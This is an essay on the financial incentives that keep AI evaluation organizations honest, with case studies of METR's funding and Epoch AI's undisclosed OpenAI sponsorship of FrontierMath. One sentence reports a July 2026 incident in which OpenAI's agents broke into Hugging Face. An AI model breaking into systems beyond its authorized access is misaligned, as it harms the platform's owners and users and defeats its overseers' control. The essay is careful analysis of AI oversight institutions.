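# What AI evaluation organizations stand to lose from a discredited finding

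## How having something to lose can keep an evaluator honest

AI evaluation organizations, or evaluators, are bodies outside an AI developer that test its models or safeguards and report the results. Some are charities, some are companies with investors, and governments run a few. They mostly test the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds, or they try to persuade it to do things its safeguards should make it refuse. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes such assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims about dangerous capabilities and the measures against them, and to add independent methods and expertise.

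Regulators, customers and journalists read the results, but almost none of them can repeat the tests. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), developers hold the data, logs and model access that a test requires, so they largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and how much becomes public. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work at evaluation bodies, so they have an interest in the complaint, but developers' control over access is not much disputed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that evaluations are costly and technically complex. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a post by fathomai, the newsletter of an advocacy group for independent verification, points out that the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, and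 that a model that passed last month may behave differently today. Even a reader with money, skill and access would therefore have trouble repeating a test, and the version that the evaluator tested may no longer exist by the time anyone doubts the result.

Readers therefore have to take the evaluator's word for it, and they need a reason to trust it. People who write about AI auditing have long pointed to reputation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that auditors with "strong reputational and professional incentives for truthfulness" could help verify developers' claims, and *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called strong incentives for accurate reporting essential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, stating that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments. But it also warns that an auditor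 may believe that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings. These two incentives conflict, and which one prevails depends on how large each is. In 1981, economists worked out how to make this comparison in studies that dealt with hamburgers and company accounts.

### A price high enough to be worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why anyone should trust a seller whose promises no court will enforce. They considered a good whose quality buyers learn only by using it. They made the generous assumption that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none buys from it again. They also took a harsh view of managers, who in their model maximize wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake.

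Their main result is that a firm may still cheat even if every customer would find out. Under ordinary competition, the price falls to the cost of production. A firm that earns only its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, because its people and equipment can earn just as much elsewhere. It makes more money by selling the cheap version at the high price once and then leaving the market. Honesty is more profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that the discounted value of all future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

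The relevant cost is what Klein and Leffler call salvageable cost, which is what the firm could recover by putting its resources to another use. In a footnote, they include what the owner's skills would earn in their best alternative use. This matters for AI evaluators because an evaluator who can cheat and then move to an equally good job has nothing at risk. The future premiums work like collateral, which the firm forfeits if it delivers less than it promised. If the premium continues forever and the interest rate is 5 percent, the collateral is worth 20 times the annual premium.

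Another footnote covers the case where everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale because it has no later ones to lose. Customers expect this and pay only for low quality, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before it either, and so on back to the first. No premium, however large, prevents this. An uncertain end does much less damage. Customers know that some firms are on their last sale, but the guarantee can still hold on average. An evaluator that lives from grant to grant usually faces an uncertain end, while a project that everybody knows will close in December faces a known one.

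Klein and Leffler's model fits AI evaluation badly in two ways. First, their customer discovers bad quality by using the product, but the reader of a safety evaluation may never discover it, because if the AI system causes no visible harm, nobody learns whether the test was any good. Second, their cheated customer is also the one who stops paying, whereas an evaluator's readers mostly pay nothing. The money comes from donors, investors, governments or developers, and the evaluator loses income only if they care that readers were misled. MacLeod, in a survey of how people enforce incomplete contracts, concludes that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism is very sensitive to the characteristics of the good, which is a reason not to apply the result to AI evaluation without adjusting it.

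### One client against all the others

Financial auditing has this split between payer and reader. A company's management hires the auditor, and investors rely on the audit. DeAngelo applied the idea of collateral to this case in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and in a companion paper the same year.

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) recounts DeAngelo's argument about auditor independence. Auditing a company for the first time is expensive, and later audits cost less because the auditor already knows the company. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to earn the money back afterward. Those later earnings, which economists call quasi-rents, depend on keeping that particular client, so the client's threat to leave gives it leverage over what the auditor reports. But an auditor who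 bends the rules for one client risks losing all the others if they find out. DeAngelo called the earnings from the whole set of clients a "collateral bond" against cheating, and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, objecting that nobody had shown the learning curve to be significant. The evidence on prices was also mixed. If large firms sold more trustworthy audits, they should have charged more for them. Simunic's earlier study of 397 American audits found that their prices were no higher on average, but a study of 136 Australian companies found that they were significantly higher.

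What survives the objections, I think most readers of this literature would agree, is a point about concentration.

In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) treats diversified fee income as key to an auditor's private incentive to do good work. An auditor with a thousand clients can afford to lose any one of them. Evaluators of frontier models have only a handful of developers to test, so a single developer can matter a great deal to an evaluator.

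### The formula

Both arguments come down to comparing a future income with a present temptation, and a short formula captures the comparison. Franchise value is the present value of an organization's future income above what its people and assets would earn in their next best use:

V = kR / (r + h)

Honesty pays, in money, if

p · f · V ≥ g + a

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the invented example |
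|---|---|---|
| R | Yearly income | $20 million |
| k | Share of that income above the next best use | 0.3 |
| r | Discount rate: how much less a dollar is worth for arriving a year later | 0.05 |
| h | Yearly chance that the income ends anyway, whatever the evaluator does | 0.15 |
| V | Franchise value | $30 million |
| p | Chance that misreporting comes to light | 0.2 |
| f | Share of V that the evaluator then loses | 0.5 |
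| g | Gain from misreporting | left open |
| a | Expected cost of publishing an unwelcome finding | left open |

The expression for V follows from looking one year ahead. At the end of the year, the evaluator receives its surplus, kR. The income then continues with probability 1 − h, in which case it is again worth V. Discounting both by one year gives V = (kR + (1 − h)V) / (1 + r), so V = kR / (r + h). When h is zero, this reduces to Klein and Leffler's perpetual premium divided by the interest rate.

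Suppose an evaluator has a sound result that the developer would rather not see in print. If the evaluator publishes the result, it keeps its franchise but bears an expected cost a, perhaps because the developer gives it less work or less access next time. If it misreports the result, it avoids a and gains g (a bonus contract, say), but runs a risk p of losing the share f of V. Publishing is the better course when the evaluator's bond, which is the expected loss from misreporting, p · f · V, is at least a + g.

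In the invented example, the evaluator earns $20 million a year, which is $6 million more than it could earn in its next best use. Dividing that $6 million by 0.05 + 0.15 gives a franchise value of $30 million. If giving in to temptation carries a one-in-five chance of exposure, and exposure would destroy half the franchise value, the expected loss, or bond, is $3 million. The evaluator would therefore resist a temptation worth $2 million but not one worth $5 million.

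Under Klein and Leffler's assumptions of perpetual income, certain exposure and total loss, the same $6 million a year would support a bond of $120 million. The 15 percent chance that funding ends anyway cuts this to $30 million. Uncertain exposure reduces it to $6 million, and partial loss to $3 million, or half a year's surplus. If the evaluator expected its income to grow by 10 percent a year for as long as it lasted, V would rise to about $52 million and the bond to a little over $5 million.

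Nobody knows p for AI evaluation, and financial auditing offers only a rough comparison. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the American securities regulator, the SEC, charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17 percent. This figure overstates p in one respect, because it counts only misstatements that came to light. It understates p in two others, because some of those auditors had themselves been deceived and had no misconduct to expose, and because an auditor can lose clients without being charged.

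The cost a often grows with V. Suppose that one developer accounts for 40 percent of the invented evaluator's franchise value and has a one-in-four chance of leaving after a damaging report. Then a is 0.25 × 0.4 × $30 million, or $3 million, which equals the bond, so any positive g favors misreporting. Halving the developer's share would help, but doubling the evaluator's size would not, since both sides of the comparison would double. DeAngelo's conclusion about large firms therefore holds for evaluators only if they depend less on each developer as they grow.

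### When the evaluator is a charity

In a company, V belongs to the shareholders, who lose it if a scandal destroys the firm and so have a strong reason to watch the managers. A charity has no owners, and its leaders may not pay out a surplus to themselves. If the invented evaluator were a charity, the loss of its $30 million would be spread across its staff, the donors who had paid to build it up, and the public that relied on its tests. The people who decide what to publish would bear only part of that loss, and that part is what can influence them.

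That part may be small financially. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. A researcher who loses a job at a charity may well find a better-paid one at a developer, unless their own role in the scandal makes developers unwilling to hire them. If we count only salaries, k could be zero or even negative.

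Evaluators who gave up salary to work on safety can still lose the freedom to choose what they investigate, their standing among colleagues, and a say in how AI develops. These losses are harder to value in money. Klein and Leffler assume managers who care nothing for honesty, which is probably a poor description of these evaluators. But commitment to safety can also bias them. An evaluator convinced that a model is dangerous may look less hard for flaws in a test that seems to prove it. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither ideological commitments nor financial ties should determine what an evaluator reports.

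Charities also tend to hold money in advance, and money already in the bank does not serve as a bond, because an evaluator keeps it whether it is honest or discredited. The same is true of a pledge that the donor cannot revoke. If the invented evaluator had an extra $50 million in reserves, its bond would still be $3 million, unless the donor could demand the gift back. Only income that still depends on the evaluator's conduct counts toward the bond, and for a charity that is mostly the next grant.

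Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, classify philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, because the provider cannot withdraw them at will. They treat credits for free use of a provider's computing or models as only partly under the evaluator's control. For standing up to a developer, the grant is plainly better because it lowers a. But the same security means that nobody can take the money away from an evaluator that misleads its readers. Credits can be revoked, but when the provider is the developer under test, the party that can revoke them is the one that least wants an unwelcome finding. A useful bond needs someone who can withhold money and who wants the truth, and a donor deciding whether to renew a grant may or may not be that person.

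For charities and firms alike, k is the hardest number to estimate. Accounts and tax filings show R, but not what the staff could earn elsewhere or what the equipment would sell for. A surplus in the accounts is no substitute, since an organization can spend its whole premium on salaries and report no surplus. Klein and Leffler noted that buyers face the same difficulty, because a high price may reflect a large premium or just inefficient production. They suggested that firms reveal the premium through conspicuous spending they could never recover, such as advertising or a luxurious storefront. An evaluator's nearest equivalent is probably years of investment in test methods and a public record that would be worth little under a disgraced name. No one has put a reliable figure on that, so any value of k is an assumption.

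### Error, carelessness and misreporting

Evaluators can get things wrong through honest error, carelessness or misreporting. An honest error is a mistake that the evaluator makes in good faith and corrects when it comes to light, such as a script that miscounts successes or a task with a shortcut that nobody had noticed. Carelessness means skipping checks that readers had good reason to assume took place. Misreporting means publishing what the evaluator knows to be wrong, or leaving out what it knows would change the conclusion. For the purposes of the bond, a finding is discredited when its audience blames the failure on the evaluator's dishonesty or carelessness. An evaluator that finds its own bug and publishes the correction may therefore lose very little.

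If honest reports could also bring disgrace, only the extra risk from misreporting would deter it. If an honest report in the invented example had a 5 percent chance of ending in the same disgrace through bad luck, the probability behind the deterrent would fall from 0.2 to 0.15, and the bond would shrink from $3 million to $2.25 million. The deterrent weakens the more often an audience punishes honest mistakes as if they were lies, though it would vanish only if honest reports ended in disgrace as often as misreports did.

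When a second team cannot reproduce a result, outsiders have trouble telling whether the cause was dishonesty, sloppiness, a newer version of the model or chance, so an evaluator that misreported can always blame chance. Records made before testing weaken that excuse. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write down their question, methods and required evidence before they test, document later changes, and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in the report. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Measures like these make dishonest evaluators more likely to be caught and give honest ones evidence to defend themselves.

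It is less clear whether the bond also prevents carelessness. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's assessment of the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach and report it. Fear of losing clients directly affects whether the auditor reports a breach, but Simunic and Stein found DeAngelo's link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovery very vague. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) offers a possible link. It models an auditor who does not know how able he is and fears that the market will lower its opinion of him. That fear alone gives him a reason to work carefully. In the same model, adding legal damages can lead him to choose to fall short of the professional standard.

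The incentive to be honest also depends on the direction of the false finding. If an evaluator reports that a dangerous model is safe, it avoids the cost a of displeasing the developer. The developer has no reason to expose the false finding, so exposure has to come from an accident, a leak or a rival's test, possibly years later. If the evaluator instead reports danger where there is none, it displeases the developer, which has the logs and the motive to rebut the report within days. The cost a then moves to the other side of the comparison, and honesty is the better choice if p · f · V + a ≥ g. The gain g remains, since a frightening result can attract publicity and perhaps donations from people worried about AI. But when an evaluator depends on developers, the same franchise value protects readers better against invented dangers than against concealed ones.

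## METR: donations, with free use of the models it tests

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research charity in Berkeley, California, tries to avoid depending on developers by relying on donations. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. It grew out of the evaluation work of another charity, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization at the end of 2023. METR studies AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and whether their developers could lose control of them. Since it sells almost nothing, the money it could lose over a discredited finding is mostly future donations.

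### Income and reserves

METR took in $13,639,155 in 2024, according to the tax data in its entry in ProPublica's charity database, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions made up 99.7 percent of the total, and the remaining $36,120 was investment income. METR spent $8,234,524, about half of it on salaries. The surplus of $5,404,631 equaled its net assets at the end of the year, so METR had begun 2024 with practically no net assets.

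At the 2024 rate of spending, this reserve would have lasted about eight months. A reserve this small makes the bond more effective, because donors who lost faith in METR could hurt it within a year. In October 2026, CNBC (2026) still described the 2024 filing as METR's most recent, so estimates of its later income have to rely on announcements.

METR has received two large donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* describes one from October 2024. A group of philanthropists that works through the conference organization TED raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and RAND, an American research institute, and about $17 million of that was for METR. METR did not state how many years the award covered. Its contributions from all donors in 2024 were about $3 million less than its share of the award, so at least that much of the award must fall outside that year's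 accounts.

The other announcement came on August 14, 2026, when METR stated in *Updates*, a list of its news, that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. It said the money would pay for work including studies of autonomous capabilities, risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. The summary doesn't say how many years the commitments cover or what conditions they carry, and Business Standard and CNBC repeated the total without adding either detail.

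The $71 million in commitments comes to $35.5 million a year if spread over two years, just under $24 million over three, and $14.2 million over five, which is barely more than the $13.6 million in contributions METR received in 2024. CNBC set the $71 million beside the 2024 figure, which invites readers to infer a fivefold rise, but this compares total commitments with a single year's income. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the commitments to get an "annualized" $142 million, which would be right only if METR raised another $71 million every six months.

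How much METR stands to lose depends even more on the conditions attached to its donations than on their total. A discredited finding can't cost METR an irrevocable pledge, but it puts nearly all of the money at risk if donors pay in yearly instalments after a review. METR may not want to publish such terms. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organization.

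### Who gives, and who may not

METR names more than a dozen supporters on its website, including the Sijbrandij, Packard and Astralis foundations, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people who work at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also receives some public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office. The list looks diversified, as Arruñada wanted an auditor's clients to be, but METR does not say how much each supporter gives, so one donor could be supplying two-thirds of the money.

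Even if METR's funding were evenly divided among its donors, this would protect it less than it seems to. An audit firm's clients have separate businesses, and each wants leniency for itself. METR's donors all want trustworthy research on AI risk, so a discredited finding would give them all a reason to leave at once. That risk gives METR a stronger incentive to be accurate. However, a donor who supplies a twentieth of the budget has little reason to check METR's work and may assume that someone else has. A general foundation probably relies on specialists to judge whether a criticism is serious, and if those specialists are donors who have already backed METR, they may be slow to agree that it is.

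Small donors have less say. According to METR's *Why donate?*, gifts through the donation platform every.org reach METR in batches and without restrictions, so a disappointed donor can only decline to give again.

METR's oldest rule is that it takes no money from AI companies. *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models. CNBC reported that METR also took no compensation for investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The one exception is that developers give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they meter the use of a model. METR calls the amount significant.

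In 2025, METR was open to gifts from employees of AI developers, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This seems to include gifts that an employee recommends from a fund that somebody else administers.

The old limit gave weak protection because it allowed employees to supply 40 percent of METR's income, the same share as the developer whose possible departure cancelled the whole bond in the invented example. Employees of several rival companies would be less likely to stop donating together than a single client would be to leave, but many of them own shares in their employer and would have had a personal reason to resent a damaging report. The ban removes that part of the cost a.

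Not having AI company employees as donors has a modest drawback. People who work with a model every day are better placed than any foundation to notice that a published finding about it is false. If they were donors, they could respond by withholding money. They can still complain publicly if their employer lets them.

METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest "where possible" and to disclose any that remain in the relevant assessment. The policy allows for some conflicts, but it makes concealing one more damaging. If a journalist found a conflict that METR had kept quiet about, METR would have broken its own written rule and could hardly claim an honest mistake.

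Even with these rules, METR still needs developers' cooperation. In its first assessment of several companies at once, it studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and donations could not have bought that access. In its report on the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected the project's design, for example by leading it to offer participants a silent exit. It also disclosed that it had cut some interesting supporting details without marking every cut. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments, although it had told them that it was not asking for approval.

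An unwelcome finding could still cost METR money indirectly. Donors support METR partly because it sees things that other researchers cannot, so it would appeal to them less if a developer shut it out. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions, which makes it harder for Anthropic to block a particular report. But the more METR's work comes to rely on such access, the more it would lose if the access ended.

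### How supporters took an admitted error

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. In March 2026, METR published a note on how modelling assumptions affect these results, and a fix that month cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

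The 20 percent cut set the estimated trend back by only about ten weeks, because the horizon grows so fast. METR has estimated that it doubled about every seven months over six years, so the cut undid roughly a third of a doubling. The correction was also small beside the uncertainty that METR had already admitted. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, had warned readers that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

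No known action by donors or developers in the following months looks like a punishment. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR listed the note among its ordinary research output and credited "generous support from donors" with helping it to hire. METR raised the $71 million over six months starting in about mid-February, so most of that period came after the correction. In November, METR also released a new version of the chart, with longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review.

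In an August 31 post on its security, METR (2026) disclosed a different kind of lapse. Attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. About six weeks later, Anthropic gave METR staff access to its internal systems.

METR's supporters may not forgive every error. METR published the March correction itself, and readers had no reason to suspect that it had concealed the problem. The correction also ran against its fundraising interest, since shorter horizons make AI progress look a little less alarming, so a donor could reasonably read it as a sign of candor. Demand for METR's work was also rising for other reasons. CNBC described evaluators as having gone in two months from a sleepy corner of the industry to being asked to rescue it. Some donors may have decided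 on their gifts before March.

The episode supports a narrower claim, that METR can correct an honest mistake without losing its income. This is good for the bond, which would be weaker if donors punished honest mistakes. But estimating f, the share of franchise value that METR would lose after a discredited finding, would require a case in which METR had hidden a flaw or skipped a check that readers relied on, and neither disclosure was such a case.

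A closer case came in September 2026, when the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR was compromised because some of the money behind it came from a philanthropist with a stake in Anthropic. His post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which did not check the claim. Anthropic announced METR's new access a month later. But the accusation targeted Anthropic too, so the company's reaction is a poor guide to what an independent donor would do. An accusation about funding is also easier to dismiss than proof that a particular finding was false.

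### What the staff would lose

What METR's staff would lose if it collapsed depends on how good their next jobs would be.

METR named eleven paid officers and employees in its 2024 filing and paid them between $141,577 and $243,560 each. Several also received pay from related organizations, which brought the highest total to $268,462. Barnes, the founder, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from related organizations.

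Pay has risen steeply since then. METR's 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates. The bottom of that range is above every salary that METR itself paid to the people named in the 2024 filing. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported advertised salaries of up to $503,000. An older hiring page described METR's pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". METR's *Careers* page now compares its base salaries with those at top AI labs.

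METR's pay still differs from developers' pay in equity. A charity has no shares to give its staff, whereas developers commonly pay researchers partly in shares, and Anthropic's were trading on the stock market by November 2026. Suppose a METR researcher earns $350,000 and a developer offers the same salary plus shares worth $200,000 a year. If METR closed and the researcher took that job, their income would go up. Both figures are invented, but it is realistic that the developer would pay more.

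Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funds and was short of talent rather than money. If it cannot fill its posts at these salaries, the people it employs must be in high demand elsewhere. Its technical staff would therefore lose little financially from a scandal unless it made other employers unwilling to hire them. That probably depends on the kind of false finding. A researcher who had invented a danger would have made enemies at the developer concerned, while one who had hidden a danger would have helped the developer, at least until the truth came out, and might still be employable as an engineer afterward.

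Some people turn down a developer's shares and stay at METR, which shows that they value something there at least as much as the extra pay. In a scandal, they would lose only the amount by which that value exceeds the pay gap. Somebody who gives up $200,000 a year for work they value at $210,000 is only $10,000 better off than they would be at the developer. We can't work out the size of this surplus from the pay gap alone.

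Operations and policy staff may have more to lose, because fewer developers are likely to compete to hire them. METR's leaders have the most to lose. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony to the United States Senate in September 2026, and the New York Times had profiled METR earlier in the year. A developer could match or exceed his salary, but it could not offer him a hearing as an independent witness. Because the leaders presumably have the final word on what METR publishes, the risk to their own standing is probably a stronger safeguard for METR than anything in its finances.

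### Low, middle and high values for METR

The table uses the formula V = kR / (r + h) with a discount rate of 5 percent. All the values are judgments, and the ones for k are the least certain. The low column combines the assumptions that make the franchise value small, so it has the highest h.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, yearly income | $14 million | $24 million | $36 million |
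| h, yearly chance that the income ends anyway | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| k, share of income above the next best use | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| V, franchise value | $0 | $16 million | $108 million |

The values of R come from spreading the $71 million over five, three and two years, assuming no other income. They also fit what is known about costs. Business Insider put the staff at about 35, and CNBC later put it at fewer than 50. The middle of the advertised salary range for researchers is $350,000. At that average, 35 people would cost about $12 million and 50 would cost $17.5 million. If salaries are still half of spending, as in 2024, total spending would be about $25 million or $35 million. The $350,000 average is probably a little high, since operations staff are likely to earn less.

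The range of METR's donors and the growth in their support suggest that h, the yearly risk of losing its funding, is low. But METR has been independent for only about three years, which is weak evidence of a low risk, because it would have had an even chance of surviving that long if the risk were as high as 20 percent. Donors' priorities could shift, governments could take over the testing, or developers could hire away too many of the staff. A 5 percent risk would mean METR could expect to last about 20 years, which is optimistic for a charity in a field this young.

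The low value of k assumes that technical staff could earn at least as much elsewhere and that METR buys its computing and office space at ordinary prices, so none of its income exceeds what these resources would earn in their next best use. The middle value assumes that staff would, on average, accept a 20 percent pay cut before leaving. Salaries are about half of spending, so this comes to a tenth of income. The high value assumes that staff would accept a 40 percent cut, which comes to a fifth of income, and adds another tenth for test methods, working relationships and a public record. The surplus in METR's accounts, 40 percent of its 2024 income, should not be used to estimate k, because it came from a young charity building a reserve.

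Most of the spread in V comes from k. With R and h at their middle values, raising k from 0 to 0.3 increases the franchise value from zero to $48 million. Moving R across its whole range, with k and h fixed, increases it only from about $9 million to $24 million.

Even the middle figure may overstate what donors could take away. If the $71 million runs for three years and donors cannot withdraw it, only income from the fourth year onward would depend on METR's conduct. Each year of waiting multiplies the value of that income by (1 − h) / (1 + r), which is about 0.86 in the middle case, so three years reduce the $16 million to about $10 million.

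## Epoch AI: one dominant donor and a late disclosure

METR names its donors but not the size of their gifts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and tests models on hard problems, publishes both. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made nine of them between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47,845,707, or 96 percent of the $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts. The latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is nearly half of that total, but Coefficient's share of gifts made before that month was still 93 percent.

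Epoch's list omits small gifts and gives no amount for a gift from Schmidt Sciences. The small gifts can't lower Coefficient's share much, since it would take at least 45 of them to bring it down to 90 percent. Paid work is a bigger gap, because Epoch names its clients without saying what they paid. It does say that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that has been true since 2022, Coefficient has supplied between just under half and 96 percent of Epoch's income.

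A donor that gives this much has good reason to read the work closely, while METR's smaller donors may not. If Coefficient decided that Epoch had misled its readers, it could end most of Epoch's donated income by itself. If Coefficient forgave Epoch, the other donors could do little, because Epoch would lose only 4 percent of that income even if they all left. The share of franchise value that Epoch would lose after a discredited finding, f in the formula, is therefore likely to be either very large or very small, depending on Coefficient's judgment.

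The main grant came every April for three years, so Epoch faced that judgment about once a year. The next large grant came 18 months later, in October 2026. If the April 2025 grant of $8.5 million had to last until then, Coefficient was supplying about $7.9 million a year, including two smaller grants for a data-center tracker and computing. The October 2026 grant would supply $11.4 million a year if it covers two years, though Epoch doesn't state its length. Epoch's franchise value would be roughly $4 million to $8 million, excluding paid work. This assumes that a tenth of the grant income exceeds what the staff could earn elsewhere, as in the middle estimate for METR, and that the yearly chance of losing it even without a discredited finding is 10 to 15 percent.

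### Developers as clients, and AI shares as savings

Epoch has worked for four of the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath, a set of advanced math problems for testing AI models, and in 2026 hired Epoch again for an audit of the FrontierMath data and a tool to verify answers to open problems. Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate models in 2025 and test its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI also used Epoch for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic worked with Epoch on a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024.

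Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidizing its partners, and it puts any profit into its own research. Epoch would therefore lose money if a developer took its business elsewhere, and that loss is part of a, the expected cost of an unwelcome finding. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish. That independence protects the text of a report, but the client can still choose not to come back.

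Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares would rise if AI advanced fast, giving it more to spend when its work matters most. Epoch doesn't name the companies or say how much it holds. The investments probably give it very little incentive to skew its findings. If Epoch held $3 million in AI shares, a tenth of it in Google's parent company Alphabet, a finding that moved Alphabet's price by 1 percent would be worth $3,000 to Epoch.

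The policy looks worse in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists, as one condition of independence, that evaluators hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. Epoch evaluates Google's models, so it would fail that condition if its AI shares included Alphabet's. Since November 2026 it has also been able to buy Anthropic's shares. A fund that excluded every company Epoch tests would remove the problem and only slightly weaken the hedge, because chipmakers would also gain from fast AI progress.

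### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written its problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. On December 20, OpenAI presented a new model, o3. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored a little over 25 percent on the benchmark, while earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2 percent.

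OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the set. It could see the problems and solutions, apart from a planned reserve of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

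Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before o3 came out. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, posted on the day of the o3 announcement, acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't disclose that the company owned the problems and could see the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians learned even less. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that these mathematicians had not known who was paying or who could see their work. Fortune identified the writer as an Epoch contractor. According to The Decoder, most contributors had believed only Epoch would use the problems.

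Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a comment under the post. He wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not systematically and without naming it. He said the contract had "specifically prevented us from disclosing" the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore did not excuse Epoch's failure to tell all of them.

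The apology was also too reassuring about the holdout, a reserve of 50 problems meant to guard against a developer doing well because it has already seen the answers. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch already had a set that OpenAI had not seen and that allowed independent checks, but Epoch was still finishing it, and OpenAI would receive the questions, though not the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was more careful. The Decoder reported that he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout.

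OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. One commenter urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributor replied that a written promise would hardly reassure them, since nobody could check whether OpenAI was keeping it. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by scoring many small experimental models against it and keeping the design changes that help. Nat McAleese of OpenAI responded publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders could not confirm that either.

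Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It contacted existing contributors individually. OpenAI remained a client, having already commissioned a harder set of problems.

### What the secrecy was worth

The FrontierMath episode comes closer to a discredited finding than either of METR's lapses, because Epoch withheld something readers would have wanted to know. But nobody showed that a published score was wrong, and the 25 percent figure was OpenAI's own. Epoch's claim to independence lost credibility, so the episode is better evidence of how Epoch's supporters treat concealment than of how they would treat a false result.

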